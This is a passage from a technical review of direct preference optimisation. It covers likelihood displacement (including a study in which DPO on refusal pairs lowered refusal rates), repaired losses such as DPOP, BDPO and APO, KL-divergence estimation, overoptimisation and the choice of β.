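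After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. This happened even though nothing in the training rewarded compliance. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

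The result depends heavily on how the pairs were made. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses, written by various models, caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. A developer who repeatedly samples pairs from an already cautious model has a setup closer to the one that caused harm.

### Similar responses

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each token has a position on a line, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1, and its score is that position multiplied by the model's internal state. Training raises No relative to Never by moving the state in the direction of No's position minus Never's, −1 − (−2) = +1. Moving the state by one unit changes the scores by −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. Probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent would then become 8, 41 and 51 per cent. The log-probability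 margin of No over Never grows by 1 nat, as intended, but Yes becomes the most likely answer.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for models that represent tokens as vectors with thousands of dimensions, as real models do. The more the chosen token's vector aligns with the rejected token's, the faster the chosen token's probability falls. The other tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the difference between those two vectors. The proof treats the model's internal states as freely adjustable, which isn't true of real models.

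For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity):

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum over the rejected one. To test the score, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The groups' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as the cause, barely predicted displacement.

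Pairs with a high score tend to have a longer rejected response, so the score partly measures length. For the refusal data, the researchers therefore normalised the score by length and trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

Despite these findings, pairs whose responses share much of their text can be useful for training. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to a model's own answers. These pairs shared more words than those in three comparison datasets, and with a suitable loss they gave the largest gains. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute displacement to similarity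 between responses but measure that similarity differently.

### The pull of the rejected response

Cho and colleagues attribute this to the loss itself. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the DPO loss as long as the chosen response keeps any nonzero probability. They add that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(rejected), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For policy A above, the derivative is 99 times as large for the rejected response as for the chosen one.

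That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because training adjusts the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. With one score per response, the derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to its own score never exceeds 1. There is still a milder asymmetry, since a response that starts at probability 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 nats of log-probability but can lose any amount.

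Long responses start with probabilities far below 1, so this ceiling matters less for them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason in *BPO*. Raising a response's probability is harder to learn than lowering it, because the model must favour one specific token at every step, whereas it can lower the probability by raising almost any other tokens.

Asadi and colleagues approach the question from the derivation of DPO. They start with an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset:

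maximise E[r(y)] − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over the dataset's responses

This sum can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence. Giving probability to an unseen response incurs no penalty, so the best policy moves probability there until the marginal gains are equal. As long as the unseen responses keep some probability, this gives

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − r_max)/β − 1

for each response in the dataset, where r_max is the highest reward of any unseen response. If r(y) is no higher than r_max, the response's probability falls to at most 1/e of its reference value, or 37 per cent. But r_max and the −1 cancel in the difference between two responses, and the remaining steps lead to the ordinary DPO loss.

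Suppose the rewards in the three-response example are 1 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one and 1 for the unseen one, with β = 1. With a full KL penalty, the best policy gives these responses probabilities of 0.54, 0.20 and 0.27, respectively. With the restricted penalty, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The relative margin is 1 nat in both cases.

Asadi and colleagues describe this as an incentive to reduce both probabilities. It is better evidence that the DPO loss allows both to fall than that it makes them fall, since the same loss also follows from the full penalty. They also measured the KL divergence of a 7-billion-parameter model on fresh samples and found that a larger β reduced it, so in practice β still limits changes to the probabilities of responses that do not appear in the loss.

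### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest repair adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(chosen)

The weight on the chosen response's gradient becomes β · σ(−βm) + α, where m is the relative margin, while the weight on the rejected response's gradient is unchanged. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part of the chosen response's weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while the added term stays at 1. The added term therefore supplies at least 95 per cent of that weight.

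In the 100-pass run by Cho and colleagues, the chosen responses approached 100 per cent probability, and the policy ended far from the reference model, as it did with plain DPO. They calculated that the loss behaves much like DPO's when α is 0.1 or below, so α needs to be chosen carefully. In the refusal experiment, an added likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more. A later section covers the limits that theory implies for such a term.

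Jiang and colleagues' method, MPO, replaces the KL penalty with the log-likelihood of the data that trained the reference model. This data covers many responses outside the preference pairs, and the method requires no sampling during training. It limits the probability of other responses only indirectly, by keeping probability on the old data.

### Holding up the chosen response

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Cho and colleagues credit to Pal and colleagues, applies a penalty only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. With a for the chosen response's log-ratio and b for the rejected one's, its loss is

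L = −log σ(β(a − b) − λβ · max(0, −a))

When a is negative, each nat of log-probability that the chosen response loses reduces the expression inside the sigmoid by (1 + λ)β instead of β. Once a reaches zero, the loss is identical to DPO's and does little to raise the chosen response's probability further. In a small test by Cho and colleagues, with four prompts and four possible responses each, DPOP stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but left it almost unchanged on one prompt, and some responses outside the pair gained probability.

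BPO, a method from Sun and colleagues, replaces the difference a − b with the smaller of a and −αb, where α is between 0 and 1. Each update then acts only on the response with the smaller term, so lowering the rejected response's probability cannot make up for a fall in the chosen one's. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.0 per cent with DPO, 43.1 with IPO, 44.9 with DPOP and 46.7 with BPO. It averaged 44.4 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of BPO's lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. BPO solved nine of them and DPOP solved seven.

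Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which Cho and colleagues proposed, limits how much the rejected response can contribute. It replaces that response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

π_mix(rejected) = λ · π(rejected) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected)

At λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability adds at most 0.69 nats to the margin. Any further increase has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. The bound on the mixture also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair never exceeds its starting value, the ratio π(chosen) / π_mix(rejected) never drops below its starting value, so π(chosen) stays above (1 − λ) times its reference value.

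Despite its name, BDPO does not bound the policy's divergence. Cho and colleagues prove that with a single pair, its best policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1, so the loss has no finite target. The floor is also guaranteed only for a single pair, because with many pairs the loss on one can rise while the average falls. In the 100-pass run, however, both BDPO and DPOP stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did.

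Their benchmark results, in per cent, come from one run per setting. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 checkable instructions.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO leads in every column, but by margins of about 1 point, which another random seed could easily reverse.

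### Giving each response its own direction

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right direction for the chosen response depends on how good it is. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and the data contain chosen responses worth 8 and rejected ones worth 6, imitating the chosen responses would make it worse. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two versions:

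APO-zero: L = −σ(βa) + σ(βb)

APO-down: L = σ(βa) − σ(β(a − b))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. Apart from a constant, the APO-zero loss equals the KTO loss summed over the pair with the reference point fixed at zero.

At the start of training, APO-zero's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's. The directions later differ because APO-zero weights each response according to its own log-ratio. If the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by 30 nats and that of the chosen response has not changed, then at β = 0.1 APO-zero pushes the chosen response up 5.5 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. But if both have fallen by 30 nats, both pushes are weak, so APO-zero does little to reverse a large drop that has already happened.

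D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the best gain among 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a mix of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the chosen responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
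| The model itself, better of two | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of its answers | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answers | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first three rows fit the argument. APO-down did best when the chosen responses were mostly worse than what the model could write, and APO-zero when they were better. In the last row, supervised fine-tuning beat all three losses with a gain of 2.45. The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction. On the August 2024 version of the test, APO-zero's lead over DPO on revised answers was only 0.9 points, down from 7.1.

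C2-DPO, the method of Asadi and colleagues, instead ties the two movements together by adding a penalty on the sum of the log-ratios:

L = L_DPO + λ · (a + b)²

C2-DPO's penalty is zero only when the chosen response gains as many nats of log-probability as the rejected one loses. The penalty uses log-probabilities that DPO has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In tests on two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters, C2-DPO beat DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with a language model as judge. However, the best policy under a full KL penalty generally does not balance the two changes in this way. If both responses are poor, both should become less likely, but C2-DPO penalizes that.

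### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and add up three terms:

- a likelihood term that raises the chosen response
- a penalty of softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p on each token t of the rejected response, where softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth version of max(0, u)
- a margin term that becomes zero once the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 1.5 nats

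The penalty on rejected tokens works against the usual aim of preference training. With δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, it rises steeply once a token's probability falls well below 29 per cent, so the model is less likely to unlearn ordinary words and grammar that happen to appear in a bad answer. The margin of 1.5 nats per token is a loose limit, since it amounts to 300 nats for two 200-token responses.

On three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, SLIME scored 0.57 to 1.00 points higher than DPO on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, the differences were within or close to the margins of error, and DPO was ahead on one model. Removing the likelihood term from SLIME lowered the MT-Bench score of Gemma 3 4B from 6.15 to 5.21, almost to DPO's 5.15, while removing the penalty on rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. The likelihood term, which is the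 older and simpler idea, therefore accounts for most of the gain. SLIME has seven settings to tune, and Afanasyev and Iov acknowledge that they tested only small models and one training dataset.

### Penalising divergence on fresh samples

Song and colleagues use the name HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) for their version of DPO with a sampled KL penalty, described earlier. The samples need no labels or reward model, but the policy must generate them throughout training. Besides the lower divergences on summarisation, they report that HyPO outperforms DPO on general chat benchmarks.

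Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need a stronger condition than RLHF to guarantee a good policy. The condition concerns coverage, or how well the reference model's responses represent those of another policy. DPO and IPO need global coverage, which means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. RLHF can rely on local coverage, which requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. This is enough because RLHF's explicit penalty keeps the policy in the region where the guarantee applies.

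Global coverage is a very demanding condition for text. There are about 10^235 possible responses of 50 tokens, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^(−235) or less. If the policy can be any distribution, C therefore has to be at least 10^235. Local coverage is a weaker condition, but it can also fail. A KL divergence of 0.5 nats still allows the policy to give a response a probability of 1 per cent when that is roughly e⁵⁰ times its probability under the reference model, because such a rare response contributes little to the average.

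### The two policies under each loss

The table applies these losses to policies A and B with β = 0.1, α = 1 for the likelihood term, λ = 5 for DPOP, λ = 0.5 for BDPO, λ = 0.01 for C2-DPO, and a weight of 0.1 on the sampled KL term. For SLIME, it uses the published settings and treats each response as a single token. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
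|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 1.61 | 0.72 | 2.79 |
| DPOP | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| BPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| BDPO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| C2-DPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| SLIME | 1.50 | 2.49 | 7.86 |
| DPO with sampled KL term | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Under six of the repairs, policy B has a higher loss than the reference model, so training that steadily lowers the loss could not end at B. APO-zero gives the two policies nearly the same loss, because its sigmoids are almost linear for log-ratios of a few nats and the loss therefore depends almost entirely on the relative margin. APO-down gives B the lower loss, as intended. Under SLIME, even policy A has a higher loss than the reference model, because A makes the rejected response too improbable.

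Only the loss in the last row includes the unseen response directly. The other losses depend only on the pair, and they give A and B different values here because the pair starts with 80 per cent of the probability. For a real pair with 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the probability, keeping the chosen response's probability fixed leaves nearly all the rest free to move. These losses can still help, since a change that preserves the probability of one good answer often preserves that of similar ones, but this depends on how the network generalises and not on the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the divergence from which the loss is derived, as a later section explains.

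### When a fall is harmless

Policy B may be the right result, since each policy is optimal if the true rewards match its implicit rewards. With β = 0.1 and the rejected response's reward set to 0, the chosen response's reward is 0.46 under both policies. Policy A is optimal if the unseen response's reward is 0.39, and policy B is optimal if it is 0.75. The preference pair contains no information about which value is correct.

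The best policy under the full KL penalty lowers the chosen response's probability whenever that response's reward is less than β log Z, where Z is the normalising sum from the derivation of DPO. A chosen response can be below this level if the model can produce much better ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, so some decrease is probably right for a model of that strength.

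Whether the probability then goes to better responses depends on how the model generalises. Song and colleagues show that DPO can find the best response even if it never appears in the data, provided that the network's structure links it to responses that do appear. In that case, both recorded responses should lose probability. Without such a link, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad response.

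Open-ended questions have many good answers, and Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction-following that displacement is often harmless in such tasks. Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. Most alternatives to a correct mathematics solution are wrong, and the main alternative to refusing an unsafe request is complying with it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

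## How far training moves the model, and when further movement makes it worse

Most of the losses covered so far use only the responses in the dataset, so a run can finish without anyone knowing the policy's KL divergence from its reference model. Measuring it requires new samples from the trained policy. Researchers who measured it found that β influences the divergence but does not determine it, and that quality often peaks before the run ends.

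### Estimating the divergence from samples

The divergence is usually estimated by averaging the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. This estimate is correct on average, but individual log-ratios vary widely and can be negative. In the earlier example with responses A and B, where the divergence is 0.37 nats, nine in ten samples have a log-ratio of 0.588 and the rest have −1.609.

Many RLHF libraries add the correction π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, which Schulman proposed in 2020, to each estimate. The correction averages zero over the policy's samples, so it does not change the expected value, and it makes every estimate non-negative. In the example, the two values become 0.143 and 2.391, and their average over the policy's samples is still 0.37. But the correction is very large when a sampled response is far more probable under the reference model than under the policy.

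Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a steadier estimator. It computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each token of a sampled response, then adds up the results. The estimate can't be negative, and they prove that its variance never exceeds that of the simple average. For one-token responses such as A and B, a single sample gives the exact answer.

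They compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The table uses one sample for each of 512 prompts.

| Estimator | Mean estimate (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| With Schulman's correction | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact divergence at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The correction made matters worse because the policy still occasionally wrote a negative review, which was much more probable under the reference model. Amini and colleagues also used their method to compute the KL penalty's gradient in RLHF. This made results vary less between runs, and the method produced 76 per cent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

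The training loss cannot replace these measurements. Policies A and B in the previous section had the same DPO loss but different divergences. The loss also depends on β. For the same policy, a relative margin of 10 nats gives a loss of 0.31 at β = 0.1 and 0.64 at β = 0.01.

### Quality rises and then falls

The first systematic measurements came from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Each run started from a model already fine-tuned on the task and made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They then measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts to the summaries in the dataset.

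For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, peaked and then declined. Runs with a smaller β ended at larger divergences. With a small β, quality peaked after about a quarter of the data, which was only about 180 updates, and then fell while the divergence kept rising. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those updates. Limiting DPO to a single pass over the data is therefore not always enough to prevent overoptimisation.

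Model size also mattered. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged further than the larger ones and had lower win rates. Its performance started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's performance declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, while IPO ended closer to the reference model at a given β. In this study's formulas, SLiC and IPO both stop widening the margin at 1/β. IPO also reduces margins that exceed that value, while SLiC does not, which may explain why IPO ended closer. Tang and colleagues also found that IPO ended closer at large β, but its trade-off between quality and divergence was no better.

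Rafailov and colleagues fitted their results with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

gain in quality = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where d is e times as large and the divergence is 7.4 times as large. A model that peaks at 10 nats would therefore be no better than its reference model at 74 nats. The formula fits with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fits about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall in the gain more firmly than the exact shape of the curve.

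Longer summaries did not fully explain the rise and fall in quality. A version of DPO that penalises length changed the trade-off, but its quality still rose and then fell. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these usual training statistics could not reliably show when quality was falling.

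The study also offers another way to interpret likelihood displacement. If supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses has made the reference model match them closely, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), the negative of the divergence with the two models swapped. This quantity must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether the policy is getting better or worse. Plotting win rates against it gave the same hump, so in these runs the chosen responses lost some probability on average as the policy improved. If the match is poor, the average log-ratio can rise, because training may bring the policy closer to the chosen responses than the reference model was.

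The researchers trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two short sequences to check that the problem is not limited to language models. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The outcome varied considerably between repeated runs, as expected for a loss with many equally good solutions.

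### What later studies found

Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in performance with DPO and SLiC on Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a much larger project that produced a family of openly documented models, similarly finds that performance rises to an optimum that depends on the task, and that further preference training lowers it.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84 per cent of direct comparisons. That gap was larger than DPO's whole improvement over the fine-tuned starting model, which was 176 points.

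The loss on held-out pairs was also a poor guide to model quality. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave, on average, a model about halfway between the best and the worst. At 0.6 billion parameters, the run with the lowest validation loss was the worst at chat. Different values of β do not explain this, because the relationship between loss and quality was just as inconsistent when β was fixed.

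In the study, scores from the first 20 to 30 per cent of training helped predict which settings would do best, so developers can drop bad settings early. The best learning rate for chat fell as models grew beyond 1.7 billion parameters, and settings chosen on one dataset did not carry over reliably to another.

### Learning rate, steps and the optimiser

β has less control over the distance than its role in the derivation suggests, partly because of the optimiser. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of β/2, but the rescaling of updates in Adam and RMSProp largely cancels the factor β. Runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 therefore begin with almost the same updates.

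The runs with β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 separate only when the margins are large enough to reduce the sigmoid weight. The weight halves at a margin of 11 nats for β = 0.1 and 110 nats for β = 0.01. At 5 nats, the weights are still 0.38 and 0.49, so if a run ends with margins of about that size, the learning rate and the number of updates have affected how far the model moved more than β has.

With Adam, the learning rate roughly caps how far each parameter moves in one update, so the sum of the learning rates over all updates roughly caps its total movement. The cap is loose because updates in different directions partly cancel. In one pass at a constant rate, the sum is the number of pairs multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size. *SmolTulu* (2024), a recipe for small models adapted from *Tulu 3* (2024), used a ratio of learning rate to batch size about 17 times that of *Tulu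 3*'s 8-billion-parameter model. On the same data, this makes the cap about 17 times as high, even though both recipes set β to 5. *SmolTulu* suggests that small models may need larger updates per example to learn complex reasoning from preferences.

### Long responses and length normalisation

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it grows with length. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, the log-ratio rises by 5 nats for a 50-token summary and by 100 nats for a 1,000-token answer. Whole-response divergences are therefore hard to compare between tasks. DPO's gradient on a pair also shrinks after a much smaller change per token when the responses are long.

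Unequal response lengths can also lower the DPO loss even when training changes every token's log-probability by the same amount. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the log-probability of every token in both rises by 0.05 nats relative to the reference model. The log-ratios are then 20 and 10, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

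L = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen / length of chosen − log-ratio of rejected / length of rejected])

In the example, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, so the loss stays at 0.69. The change also gives β a different scale. For two responses of equal length, a normalised β of 5 works like a plain β of 5 divided by that length:

| Tokens per response | Equivalent plain β | Relative margin at which the weight halves |
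|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 11 nats |
| 500 | 0.01 | 110 nats |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1,100 nats |

For any response longer than 50 tokens, a β of 5 in the length-normalised loss is a looser constraint than the usual 0.1 in the unnormalised loss. The normalised loss corresponds roughly to a penalty on the average log-ratio per token, rather than to the original KL penalty, so long responses can diverge more in total.

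A small average change per token can hide large changes in individual tokens. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examined individual tokens after training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Most log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token lowers the average of a 200-token response by only 0.05 nats but makes the response about 22,000 times less probable. Im and colleagues suggest that DPO can improve a model's writing even while the chosen responses lose probability because a few tokens account for much of the loss.

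Their remedy adds a penalty to length-normalised DPO. It adds the typical per-token probability of the chosen response to that of the rejected response, and penalises any change in this sum from its value under the reference model. The penalty mostly affected the outlying tokens. They report relative gains of over 20 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9 per cent on general benchmarks for the Llama model. Because the method also normalises length, the penalty may not account for all of these gains.

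### What happens to the best policy as β changes

Raising β is meant to move the best policy towards the reference model, and lowering β is meant to move it towards the preferences. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) examines whether this happens. In many public datasets, each pair of responses has only one label, so the recorded preference is always unanimous. As in Azar and colleagues' example, DPO's best policy then does not depend on the reference model at any finite β. Trained models do stay closer to the reference model at larger β, which Hu and colleagues attribute to early stopping and other limits on training.

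These limits also break DPO's equivalence with RLHF, just as a restricted network does. In a three-response problem with the same penalty on the policy added to both methods, the two solutions matched when the penalty was zero and diverged as it grew.

When each pair has many labels that disagree, β does trace a path, but the path does not end where one might expect. Suppose people's preferences fit scores that correspond to probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for A, B and C, so that they prefer A to B two thirds of the time. DPO's best policy multiplies each reference probability by the corresponding one of these, raised to the power 1/β, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a reference model that has the opposite ranking, the path is:

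| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

As β falls, the policy puts nearly all its probability on A, and no value of β gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent. IPO ends at the same point, although its policy still moves there gradually as β falls, even when every label is unanimous. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family containing both can move the policy from the reference model to the preference probabilities as β falls. This is a defect only for a developer who wants answers to appear in proportion to their popularity, because one who wants the most popular answer every time can use a small β.

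Their other result matters more widely. They prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss in the family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is badly wrong must also disturb it on prompts where the reference model is already good, because the loss applies the same β to both. For example, if the reference model matches the preferences on a prompt by giving three responses probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, DPO's best policy at β = 1 changes them to 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

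Their alternative, TYPO, takes the reference model out of the comparison and puts it in a separate penalty:

L = log(1 + π(rejected)/π(chosen)) + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The penalty needs samples only from the reference model, which developers can generate once before training. It also gives a finite solution when one response in a pair is always preferred. If the two responses start equally likely, the preferred one's optimal probability is 75 per cent at λ = 1 and 95 per cent at λ = 0.1. Most of the supporting experiments use three-response problems, and the only language model tested was Pythia 2.8B.

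### Choosing β for each batch or pair

If no single β suits every prompt, one option is to vary it during training. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the best value depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, whose responses are often close in quality, and on a second version with a wider gap, in which a small model wrote the rejected responses. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 per cent on the original pairs, but a larger β helped on the second version.

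Their method sets β for each batch:

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)]

M is the batch's average difference in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses, M₀ is a running average of M, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose M is 0.5 above the running average has a β of 0.13. The method also samples 80 per cent of each batch for training, favouring pairs whose difference is near the average. Extreme differences may indicate a wrong label or a pair from which the model has nothing left to learn.

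Together, the two changes raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 51.5 to 57.1 per cent. Varying β alone gave 55.2 and filtering alone 53.4. Setting β separately for each pair did worse than leaving it fixed:

| Share of easy pairs | Fixed β | β per pair | β per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β when each pair has its own. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue instead that the rule itself is wrong. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates for each pair whether a slightly different β would separate the two responses better. Training a new model for every β would be far too slow, so they approximate its next-token scores from the two models at hand:

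- for a slightly smaller β, β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) · policy's scores − ε · reference model's scores
- for a slightly larger β, β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) · policy's scores + ε · reference model's scores

If the policy margin increases steadily from the larger β to the smaller one, the pair gets the smaller β. If it increases steadily in the other direction, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise, β stays the same. With ε = 0.01, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.099 or 0.101 when it changes. The average β over the batch is the starting value for the next batch, so small changes can accumulate.

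ε-DPO loses one of DPO's conveniences. DPO needs only one stored number per response from the reference model, whereas these formulas need its score for every possible next token. For a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 64 million numbers, so in practice the reference model would usually stay in memory.

The two methods often adjust β in opposite directions. β-DPO raises β when the implicit rewards already separate the responses widely, while ε-DPO tends to raise it when they barely do. The gradient weight, β · σ(−βm), explains why both can seem reasonable. At a margin m of 2 nats, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the weight from 0.045 to 0.080. At 20 nats, it lowers the weight from 0.012 to 0.004. Raising β therefore strengthens the update on pairs the policy has hardly learned and weakens it on pairs it has learned well. ε-DPO uses the first effect to concentrate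 training on confusing pairs, and β-DPO uses the second to reduce the influence of easy ones.

Lee and colleagues tested whether ε-DPO simply moves the model further by training Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with β at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotting win rate against KL divergence. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also had a higher win rate than TR-DPO at the same divergence. TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, diverged further than both DPO and ε-DPO. The win rates came from a small preference model, and the curves are rough because each is based on only four values of β.

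On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 40.3 per cent with DPO, 43.4 with β-DPO and 46.4 with ε-DPO. The first two figures come from other groups' reports, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. MT-Bench scores did not differ between DPO and ε-DPO on this model. In the same setting, a larger ε made both quality and divergence rise faster, so some of ε-DPO's benchmark gain may come from moving the model further from its reference in the same number of updates.

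### Settings that developers have published

The most detailed public recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Tülu and OLMo families. *OLMo* (2024) used plain DPO with a β of 0.1, the usual value at the time, and made three passes through the data. *Tulu 3* switched to the length-normalised loss, and later recipes kept it. Learning rates in the table are in millionths.

| Recipe | Loss | β | Learning rate |
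|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMo*, 7B | DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.5 |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.2 |
| *SmolTulu*, two versions | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct, 7B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1.0 |
| *Olmo 3* Think, 7B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.08 |
| *Olmo 3* Think, 32B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.07 |

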